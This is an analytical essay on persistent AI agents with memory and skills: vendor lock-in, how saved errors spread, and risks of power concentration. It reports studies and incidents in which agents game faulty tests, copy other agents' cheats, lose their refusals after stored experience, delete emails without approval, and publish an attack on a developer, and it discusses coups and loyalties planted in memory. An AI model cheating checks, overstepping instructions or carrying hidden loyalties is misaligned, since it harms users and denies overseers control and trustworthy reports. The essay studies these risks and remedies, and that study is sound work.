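| Feature | Ordinary software | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where improvement happens | Mostly in the vendor's product | In the vendor's product and in each customer's notes and skills |
| What a late adopter receives | The current version, with all past improvements | The current base model and harness, with an empty memory store |
| What a customer can lose by switching | Old records, settings and staff's practice with the product | The same, plus learned rules, tested skills and the track record behind its permissions |
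| Who starts the work | Usually a person, sometimes a timer | A person, a timer or an event, and the agent then decides on the steps |
| How authority changes after purchase | Seldom, when an administrator changes a setting | It can widen whenever someone clicks "Always allow" |

The empty memory store matters less than it seems if the work is simple, because a competitor's agent might learn its main suppliers' habits in a few months. The competitor would also gain little from obtaining the oven maker's notes, which are valuable mainly to the company where the agent wrote them.

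Permissions are harder to rebuild than notes. If the oven maker changes vendors, it can copy the old agent's permission settings in an afternoon, but the clerk has no evidence yet that the new agent can be trusted with them. In the earlier example with batches of 50, the agent could book invoices on its own only after its bookings for 400 invoices had been reviewed. A careful company would put the replacement through the same review, even if it started with all the old notes.

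### How much of this is new

Ordinary software also accumulates things that are hard to replace. After ten years, an accounting system holds the company's supplier records, posting rules and past transactions, and the clerk knows its menus by heart. A company that changes systems has to transfer the records and retrain the clerk.

Trained users can keep a whole market on one product. The economic historian Paul David argued that this happened with the QWERTY keyboard. According to Puffert, typing schools taught touch typing on QWERTY first, and the supply of trained typists encouraged offices to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn encouraged more people to learn the layout. Researchers disagree about how much efficiency was lost as a result. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which the rival Dvorak layout was at most 2% to 6% more efficient.

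Some older products learned from individual customers too. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* cites Dragon, a dictation program that became more accurate the longer one person used it, and thermostats that learn when a household likes to be warm. Scheduled programs have also long run overnight, and companies have let software make routine payments without approval for each one.

Most of the differences in the table are therefore matters of degree, but they can be large. A programmer could have written the rule about one supplier's freight charges into the old accounting system, but hardly any company would have paid for it. The agent saves such a rule after one sentence from the clerk, so it becomes practical to store hundreds of small exceptions that only she knew before.

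The kind of authority that companies delegate has changed more. When a company lets its accounting system pay approved invoices on their due date, it knows in advance what the program will do. When it lets an agent email suppliers about missing credit notes, it is authorizing messages that nobody has written yet, to people who may answer in unexpected ways. The company may also widen the agent's permission because the agent has done well, whereas an ordinary program that has paid invoices correctly for years wouldn't be given the job of negotiating with suppliers for that reason.

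### When a learning lead lasts

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study competition between vendors whose products learn from customers. They distinguish two kinds of learning. With across-user learning, data from all customers improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps uses information from its drivers to predict traffic. With within-user learning, each customer's data improves the product only for that customer. The note about pallets is an example of within-user learning, while a vendor that trains its model on thousands of clerks' corrections uses across-user learning.

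In their model, a product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. The standalone value s is what it is worth before it has learned anything, and f(N) is the extra value after N periods of learning, up to some maximum. An established vendor I competes on price with a new vendor E. The new vendor wins if its advantage in standalone value is at least Δ:

Δ = L(I) − L(E)

L = (1 − δ) · [f(N) + δ · f(N + 1) + δ² · f(N + 2) + …]

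L is an average of what the product's learning is worth now and in later periods if the product keeps the customer. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period counts compared with this one.

An established vendor is much better protected when its agent keeps learning for years than when the learning soon levels off. Suppose each month of experience at the oven maker lets an agent save the clerk one more hour a month, up to a maximum of ten. The current agent has reached the maximum, a new vendor's agent starts from nothing, and δ is 0.99 per month. L is then 10 for the current agent and about 9.5 for the new one. The new agent needs a standalone advantage worth only about half an hour a month, because the company expects to use it for much longer than the ten months it takes to catch up. If learning continued at the same pace for 60 months, the new agent would need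 an advantage of about 15 hours a month.

The company would still save less time in the first months after switching. In the model, the new vendor can make up for this with a low price because it expects to earn the money back later. A real vendor may not be willing or able to wait that long.

The model also suggests that companies should negotiate before teaching an agent their business. The winning vendor earns less from within-user learning than from equivalent across-user learning, because customers who foresee the future cost of switching demand a lower price at the start.

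Hagiu and Wright conclude that customer data gives a vendor a strong position only if the data adds high and lasting value, is proprietary, has few substitutes, and leads to improvements that rivals can't easily copy. Data from smart thermostats doesn't meet these conditions because a thermostat needs little of it to learn a household's habits. That helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now has strong competitors.

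The invoice agent's notes partly pass this test. Rivals can't copy the notes because they can't see them, but the agent learns most of them within a year or so, and some go out of date. Learning to handle rare cases may prolong the lead. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes much more data than reaching 90% did, but is worth a great deal. Similarly, notes that reduce the invoice agent's errors from 2% to 0.2% may save little time by themselves, but they could let the clerk stop checking every booking.

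These conditions concern vendors competing for customers. For the oven maker to gain a lead over a rival, the agent's knowledge also has to matter in the oven market. Perfect bookkeeping probably won't sell many ovens, but an agent that has learned which suppliers give discounts, and when, might lower the price of every oven the company makes.

### Do early adopters pull away?

Bain, a management consultancy, expects persistent agents to give early adopters a large lead. Elk, Whitten and colleagues argue in *Decision 6*, a guide for executives, that agents can record what works in thousands of interactions and use it in later work without waiting for people to write it up. They claim that early movers therefore gain their lead "faster than in any previous technology wave."

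Their examples show learning inside individual companies. At Shopify, which makes software for online stores, each team can reuse the data and experiments of earlier teams, so new agents become cheaper to build. Agents at Shopify ran 400 experiments on a process that people already considered well optimized, and one experiment brought a meaningful gain. At Madrigal Pharmaceuticals, every failure becomes a test case, and applications that once took weeks to build now take hours. The Madrigal account comes from LangChain, which presents the company as one of its success stories.

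But neither example compares an early adopter with a later one, and Elk and colleagues give no figures for earlier waves of technology. Bain also sells advice on AI programs, so it benefits when executives worry about falling behind. In another brief, *AI's Next Operating Model*, Bain says that most organizations should not yet treat long-running agents as ready for broad deployment, and that many of the agents' capabilities remain unproven at scale. This advice is sensible, but it makes it harder to believe that what such agents have learned has already opened a large gap.

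Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. Medicine is one of their examples. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the next question is how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

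This argument is about society as a whole and doesn't settle whether early adopters keep their lead. Slow organizational change limits what the first companies can do with their agents, which gives others time to catch up. But slow change can also protect a company that has already changed, because a competitor that can buy an agent in a day may still need years to agree on who reviews the agent's work and what the agent may do on its own.

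So far, the evidence fits Kapoor and colleagues' view better. The software company that doubled its pull requests ran short of reviewers, and more code led to only slightly more finished software on GitHub. Direct evidence on early adopters is thin. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match later results in their industries. Three quarters of US businesses don't yet use AI in any function, so nobody can yet measure how quickly later adopters catch up.

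### What followers can buy or rebuild

Later adopters can now buy much of what the first adopters had to build. Anthropic's hosted agent service, launched in April 2026, supplies isolated containers, saved state and protection for login credentials. AI Central reports that developers otherwise spend months building these, and that the service costs eight cents per session-hour on top of normal token prices. A company that built its own harness in 2025 may have learned a lot from the work, but it no longer has software that its competitors lack.

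New base models can also make early work obsolete. For example, a company that started with Claude Opus 4.5 never had to write the resets that Sonnet 4.5 needed. The same happened on a larger scale in speech recognition. Dragon's users spent time training the program to understand their voices. Hagiu and Wright explain that newer systems, trained in advance on existing databases, needed little or no training by each speaker, so many companies could offer new customers good speech recognition immediately.

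A better model can't guess that one company books pallets to warehousing, but it may be able to learn this from the company's records. A competitor that starts late still has years of its own bookings, and a capable agent could read them in its first week and write down the pattern for each supplier. Bain answers this objection in its brief by saying that "rediscovery is not continuity", because an agent that reconstructs the past still has to work out why people made their decisions. The bookings might show that the clerk accepted €90 for freight, but not that her limit was €150. An early adopter's remaining lead therefore depends on how much of its agent's knowledge was never in anyone's ordinary records.

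Skills are fairly easy to move between vendors because they share a format, though the scripts may need changes if the new agent has different tools. Notes can move too, if the company can export them, and the banking experiment suggests that a different model can benefit from them. Experience that a vendor has trained into an adapter is harder to move, because an adapter works only with the model it was made for. Bain warns that a company whose agent's memory is locked inside a vendor's platform has outsourced its institutional memory.

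Portability helps the oven maker leave its vendor, but it doesn't give the notes to a competitor. Governments could go further and require vendors to share customer data with rivals, but Hagiu and Wright find that this can leave customers worse off. A new vendor that expects to receive the established vendor's data has less reason to offer low prices in the meantime.

Companies that don't want to depend on a single vendor can also use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes an analysis by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a benchmark score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap varies a lot between developers, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released.

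Three months is a short delay, but such a model is hard to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September report by Mozilla, which promotes open models, that lists 64 or more specialized chips for running Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small company would therefore probably rent an open model from a host. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed models and 57% have adopted open ones. It also reports that Mozilla attributes the preference for closed models mainly to the work of deploying and managing open ones.

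Open models do little to close a gap between two oven makers, since both can already buy the best closed model the day it comes out. Open models matter more if a vendor raises its prices or withdraws a model that one company's skills depend on. That company can then move its notes and skills to an open model a few months behind the best closed one, and keep the local knowledge that no new model would supply.

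How long a head start lasts also depends on whether the gains compound. In the growth model, one agent starts three months before its rival. If its lessons bring no extra work, it is 96 lessons ahead when the rival begins, but only about one ahead after two years. If each lesson brings enough new work for growth to continue, the lead grows from 139 lessons to about 345 over the same period.

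## How errors, bad habits and unwanted goals persist

The lessons that give a persistent agent an advantage can also be wrong. A mistake made by a chatbot without memory usually ends with the conversation. A persistent agent can save the mistake as a rule, apply the rule in later runs, pass it on to other agents, and act on it under a standing permission while nobody is watching.

### One wrong rule, from February to June

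Suppose a steel supplier accidentally bills the oven maker twice for one delivery, under two invoice numbers. The clerk deletes the second booking and writes "Duplicate, ignore." The agent turns this into a rule: "WHEN a supplier sends two invoices for the same amount within a week THEN discard the second." The rule should also have required both invoices to cite the same delivery note, because a packaging supplier often delivers two identical loads in a week and correctly bills for both.

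| Date | What happens | Where the rule is now |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | The agent saves the rule | Its memory store |
| February 16 | It discards a valid packaging invoice. The clerk has no draft to correct, so the agent rates the rule as helpful | Its memory store |
| February 23 | It revises its statement-check skill and adds a step that treats a second invoice for the same amount within a week as a duplicate | Memory and skill |
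| March 2 | The packaging supplier's statement lists the discarded invoices. The monthly check treats them as duplicate charges, and the agent emails the supplier overnight to ask for credit notes | Memory and skill, with effects outside the company |
| April 13 | A new agent at the second plant starts with a copy of the notes and skills | Memory and skill at both plants |
| June 15 | The packaging supplier refuses to deliver until the company pays | Memory and skill at both plants |

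If each plant gets one such invoice a week, the agents wrongly discard 17 at the first plant and 9 at the second. An agent that had no memory and misjudged one invoice in twenty would probably have made one or two mistakes with the same 26 invoices. The total number of errors from a saved rule is the number of matching cases per week times the weeks until someone notices, added up over every copy of the rule.

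Some of the agent's strengths delayed the discovery. The clerk no longer read each booking because the agent had standing permission. The monthly check would normally have found the missing invoices, but it now contained the same wrong step. When the clerk deleted the rule from the first agent's memory, the step in the skill and both copies at the second plant remained.

### Bad habits from ordinary work

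The duplicate rule was wrong from the start, but an agent can also develop a bad habit from experiences that were each harmless. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, an early study of the problem, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for when an agent changes itself as it works and ends up behaving in ways nobody intended.

In one simulation, a customer service agent worked for 100 rounds and saved its experiences, and researchers tested it every ten rounds. It behaved well for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating, and by round 60 its share of unsafe answers had jumped. It had learned from that single event that refunds bring good ratings, so a company that tested it in round 50 would have had no warning.

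Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent before and after it had saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with seven base models. The agents gained experience only from harmless tasks, yet all of them carried out more harmful requests afterwards. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with general instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase. The agents showed no sign of recovering, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

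This is probably because records of successful work show an agent how to get things done but rarely when to stop. The invoice agent could have a hundred notes on how to clear an invoice and none on when not to clear one. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may be weaker in newer ones.

Skills an agent saves from earlier work can cause harm when it later does harmless tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for creating skills, all with the same base model. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, then did three harmless tasks in a fresh session that kept only its skills. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the fresh session.

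Most of that harm came from the malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with the previous study, which measured how agents respond to harmful requests. Harmless experience seems to make agents more likely to carry out such requests, but it seldom leads them to do harm unprompted.

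Hostile text can also stay in an agent's memory and influence later runs, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes. The same survey warns that notes about safety can become harder to find as notes about completing tasks accumulate.

Wrong rules may last, since no method that Lin and colleagues tested reliably revised outdated ones. But a wrong rule in memory may have no effect, because agents often ignore short lessons and rely more on records of whole past runs. Zhao and colleagues found that using larger models did not eliminate this difference. A saved record of a bad booking may therefore do more damage than a bad rule about bookings.

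### How cheating spreads between agents

The second plant's agent got the duplicate rule because someone copied the notes. Agents can also pick up bad behavior just by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. (In a preregistered experiment, the researcher fixes the design and predictions in advance.)

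Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled as accepted or not.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

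| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, rejecting it in nearly every case | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents working without it and with an empty record.

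Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may look like permission, which fits the large effect of the labels. A cheat also gives the agent a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected.

The effect of one accepted cheat in the record differed a lot between models. With GPT-4.1, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while with GPT-5.6 Terra it went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

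Vaid tested how far one cheat could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because Vaid placed only the first cheater, later exposure wasn't random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records.

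Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team chat about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents still cheated, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. In the networks, 12% cheated with warnings from the honest agents, compared with 30% without them.

The evidence that cheating lasts is weaker than the evidence that it spreads, and most of the habit seems to have disappeared when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

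Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid inserted the first cheat in most experiments. But accounts departments have weak checks too. If the first plant's agent gets a statement past the automatic check by booking the difference to "miscellaneous", the second plant's agent may find an approved example to copy.

### Two agents in real use

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

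Meta's AI Alignment director said the method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier context, and the instruction to wait got lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the instruction was only in the chat. OpenClaw's memory file survives compression, but the agent didn't write the rule there until after the deletions, when it promised to get approval in future.

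The incident is well documented for its kind, but the reports are based on Yue's own posts. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

In this case, the job and the inbox access outlasted the limit on them. The same could happen to the invoice agent if the clerk types "don't email anyone this week" into a long conversation. A permission setting that blocks email would still work after the agent lost that message. The agent's new rule is safer in the memory file than in the chat, but it works only if the agent follows it.

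In the other case, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which contributed code to scientific software, published a long post attacking a volunteer developer after he rejected its code. The developer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The anonymous operator didn't know when that line had entered the file.

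The agent may therefore have written itself a more combative character over time. But the operator may have written most of the file, and nobody has published a version history that would show who wrote what. The developer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it.

### Could an agent keep a goal of its own?

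An agent's stored state can carry a goal that someone else put there. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six agents on a coding project the aim of promoting an idea, such as saving whales or putting AI in charge of people. Some of the others took up the idea and wrote it into their own memory files. In a second setup, ideas passed along a chain of agents even though the researchers wiped each agent's context between sessions.

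The harmful ideas spread less well than the harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were not. A short warning in the instructions made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited.

None of these studies documents an agent forming a goal its users don't want and preserving it through its notes, so this remains conjecture. The refund agent comes closest, but it learned a shortcut to good ratings and did nothing to protect it. Stronger evidence would be an agent that started with clean memory, wrote notes that led later sessions toward an unwanted goal, and restored those notes after someone removed them.

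An unwanted goal that didn't come from the model's training would have to be in the agent's stored state, where people can look for it. But in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the danger came from many individually harmless entries combined, so someone who read them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

### Finding the source and every copy

The first remedy is to track provenance. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording each memory's source, whether it is still valid, and which actions and later memories it influenced. With such a record, the clerk could start from the February rule and find the 26 invoices, the emails, the skill and the copies at the second plant.

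Provenance is less useful for spotting the bad rule. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested whether marking a memory's origin helps an agent decide what to trust, and found that it helps only if the mark correlates with the memory being correct. The duplicate rule came from a real correction by the clerk, so its mark would have been among the most trustworthy in the store.

Deleting the source isn't enough either, because summaries and skills made from it remain. In tests reported in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), memory systems that didn't repair these descendants left the agent exposed to invalid material in 69.8% to 94.3% of cases. Withdrawing every descendant and rebuilding it from sound material cut this to zero. This also recovered over 90% of the usable descendants, with 57% to 76% of the work of repairing everything. But reaching zero requires a complete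 record of what each item was made from. *Always-On Agents* points out that if a summary drops its sources, a repair can no longer trace it back to them.

### Review before saving and sharing

A check before the agent saves or shares a lesson can stop a fault earlier. Mao and colleagues built one that looks for unsafe steps when an agent writes a skill and again when a later task retrieves it. These are the results in the fresh session, averaged over two ways of writing skills:

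| Protection | Tasks with harm | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Checks for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Checks for safety | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Gentler checks for safety | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The strict safety check reduced useful work by 12.7 percentage points, because removing an unsafe step sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. The gentler version, which tests a repaired skill on harmless tasks before replacing the original, reduced it by only 1.3 points. The second row is perhaps the most interesting for an ordinary company, because checking only for usefulness removed more than half the harm and also improved the work.

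Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The oven maker could do this by trying each new rule on fifty old invoices before the second plant gets it. Including two identical deliveries from last year would have exposed the fault in the duplicate rule. But someone has to choose the test cases, and a clerk who is already short of time for corrections may not want the extra reading.

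Simpler remedies help less. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, which cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% in hand-built cases. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. Rewording a memory may not be enough, since *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that biased judgments still affected later tasks after a model had rewritten them.

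### Rolling back and starting over

If a new value overwrites an old one, nobody can restore the old one when the update turns out to be wrong. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) proposes a store that shows the agent only the current value but keeps the earlier ones, with their sources and status. The clerk could then reverse a single bad update.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every change and lets users ask in plain words to return to an earlier one. Google's Vertex AI already lets developers restore earlier versions of individual memories if they know the version's ID. Rolling back the whole store is simpler when nobody knows how far an error has spread. For the oven maker, going back to February 1 would also discard 19 weeks of good rules, and it wouldn't unsend any emails or pay the packaging supplier. Su and colleagues leave such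 outside effects to whoever builds the application.

*memorywire* (2026) uses a score for recovery from hostile entries that captures this tradeoff:

RC = [2 · ER · UR / (ER + UR)] · RR

ER is the share of bad entries removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, and RR measures how well the cleanup prevents bad entries from returning. A cleanup that removes 90% of the bad entries, keeps 60% of the useful memory and prevents any bad entries from returning scores 0.72. Removing nothing or deleting the entire memory scores zero.

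Some entries mix a bad instruction with a true fact, and no automatic method in the tests could remove the instruction without losing the fact. The duplicate rule has a similar problem, because the steel supplier did bill twice. Deleting the rule would remove a useful warning, so the clerk should add the condition about the delivery note instead.

A periodic reset clears faults that nobody has noticed. If the oven maker had wiped its agent's memory and skills on April 1, the duplicate rule would have been gone before the second plant copied it. But the agent could learn the same wrong rule from the next real duplicate, and it would lose much of what it had learned. In the earlier growth model, an agent whose lessons bring no extra work levels off at 200 lessons. With a reset every three months, it would have only about 53 on average, and with a reset every year, about 129. Frequent resets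 would also end any compounding, since each cycle starts from nothing.

The company can get part of the benefit of a reset without losing the notes. Each month, it could also run the agent on a sample of invoices with its memory and skills switched off, much as Lin and colleagues did in their trading tests. In February, that version would have booked the second packaging invoice, which the regular agent discarded. The clerk would need to check only the invoices where the two disagreed, though in many of those the stored rule would be right, as it was with the pallets.

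## Whether a lead becomes lasting power or dependence

The oven maker can wipe its agent's memory because the clerk still knows how to book an invoice. If she had retired without a successor, wiping it would stop the bookkeeping. Two arguments raise similar concerns about whole institutions. The first is that somebody could use a lead in AI to take power. The second is that people could hand over so much work to AI that they can't get it back, even if nobody tries to take power.

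### A lead that turns into power

The argument about taking power needs four premises:

1. A company, a state or a small group gains a lead because its agents learn from its work.
2. The lead grows faster than rivals can copy it.
3. The group can then do without the many people whose cooperation it used to need.
4. Courts, voters, rivals and the group's own staff can't stop it.

In *AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue for the third premise. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but sufficiently capable AI could do their work. They describe three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties built in, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. None of these requires agents that learn on the job, so a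 learning lead is only one possible route to a coup.

The evidence for the first premise is modest. Agents get better at work they have seen before, but a lead in booking invoices gives the oven maker no power over anyone. AI developers and governments could more plausibly gain such power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. This shows that the market is concentrated, but not that learning from customers' work made it so.

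The second premise is the weakest. In the growth model, a lead keeps growing only if each lesson brings in enough new work, and nobody has measured whether it does. Rivals also catch up quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to the public, though with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

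A short lead can still matter when progress is fast. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a leader with a time horizon of 27 hours is three months ahead of a follower with one of about 15 hours. If both keep doubling at that pace, the ratio between their time horizons stays the same, so the lead grows only if the leader improves faster than its followers.

### Orders without people to refuse them

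As an example of the third premise, suppose an interior minister wants to ban opposition rallies before an election. If 400 officials in 40 towns decide on the permits, some will refuse and one will probably call a newspaper. If AI agents decide instead, the minister needs cooperation only from the three people who control their instructions.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give an order and the likelihood that people will obey it. Human staff tend not to follow every order from those entitled to give it, and the paper argues that agents have no such tendency. This moves power to whoever designs and configures the agents, so they are not neutral.

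Agents can also refuse, if their developers have trained them to. But copies of one model will tend to refuse or comply together, whereas 400 officials each decide for themselves. The model's training and the agents' instructions therefore matter more than any one official's conscience did.

A government may not need a lead in AI to use it this way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that support authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. It finds recurring features, such as merged databases, overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, and these features don't necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI. This makes the third premise more plausible but the first two less relevant, since control of an institution may be enough.

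Turning capability into rule is a much larger step for a group outside government. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Claude Mythos makes it possible for a smaller coalition to cause targeted disruption. But a group that shut down a power grid would still have to get people to obey it afterward.

The plotters also have to trust their agents. One commenter on the coups report points out that a group using AI to seize power can't easily use humans to keep the AI in check, which would make it easier for AI systems with their own aims to take power instead.

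### Who else has agents

Persistent agents can store the minister's order and keep refusing permits after the team of three has left. A secret loyalty could also be stored in a note or a skill. Anyone who can write to the agent's memory could plant such a note, whereas hiding a loyalty in a model's weights requires access to its training.

The same stored state can expose the plan. Officials can agree on something in a corridor and leave no record, but an agent's instructions are saved in a file and its refusals in a log. An investigator with access to both could count the permits refused to each party and find the instruction that caused the refusals. This works only if the minister can't edit the log or choose the investigator.

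The fourth premise depends on who else can use agents. A local newspaper's agent could read every city payment each night and remember last year's, which no reporter has time to do. A comment on *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* argues more generally that people are more likely to keep one another in check when power is spread widely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* raises the opposite concern, that those already in power can make more use of AI than the people meant to restrain them.

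A ministry can keep its advantage over a newspaper even when both use the same model, because the newspaper lacks the ministry's records and its authority to refuse a permit. Agents strengthen citizens and overseers most where the law already gives them information or rights they can use, such as published accounts or a right to appeal.

Together, the premises don't support a forecast that a firm will gain lasting power through learning. The danger is greater where a group already controls an institution that can use force, because agents could remove one of the main limits on it even if they never learned anything.

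### Handing over tasks one at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without a coup or a hostile AI. Applied to persistent agents, the argument has five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work.
2. Institutions hand tasks to agents one by one, because each handover saves time or money.
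3. Knowledge of how to do the work moves from staff into the agents' memory and skills.
4. Taking the work back then costs more than anyone will pay.
5. This happens in so many institutions that people permanently lose influence over them.

The original argument requires only capable models, because an institution can stop needing people even if its AI has no memory. Persistence matters mainly for the third and fourth premises.

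Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise with the example of states that rely on oil revenue. Such a state depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Most other states need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who follow orders. If AI did most of this work, elections could continue while one of the main reasons to respect their results weakened.

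Davidson, who co-wrote the coups report, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough. He argues that people could lose their wages and still own the companies, land and computers that earn the income. They could tax whatever AI systems earned, and their spending would still shape what the economy and culture produce. He expects ownership to become very concentrated, but thinks this would give a few people great power rather than leave everyone powerless.

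The paper addresses part of this objection. If people live on money that the state collects from AI companies and hands out, they depend on a state that no longer needs their work. Redistribution solves the income problem but makes it more important that the government stays accountable.

Owners can also keep formal control after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he doesn't decide how to spend them. But English kings lost that power through open conflict rather than quiet delegation. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. This history is therefore poor evidence that formal and real power separate without anyone noticing.

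### Would people resist?

The second premise has some support from ordinary business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each handover to a persistent agent can look reasonable and stay well controlled while the handovers together still disempower people. It argues that companies' risk assessments hardly account for harms such as the loss of dignity at work, because they aren't financial.

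Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out society's response and include only feedback loops that make the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and large differences between countries. Even the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

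This is a strong objection to the idea that a whole society would slide smoothly into dependence. It is weaker for a single office, where each step may be too small to fight over. Few people will protest when an agent starts checking supplier statements. They are more likely to act after a visible failure or a round of layoffs, and by then the office may already have lost the people who knew how to do the work.

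### Where the knowledge goes

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer." It cites evidence that people who use AI heavily lose some skill and vigilance, and that newcomers may never acquire the skill. Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from chatbots, not from years of work with persistent agents.

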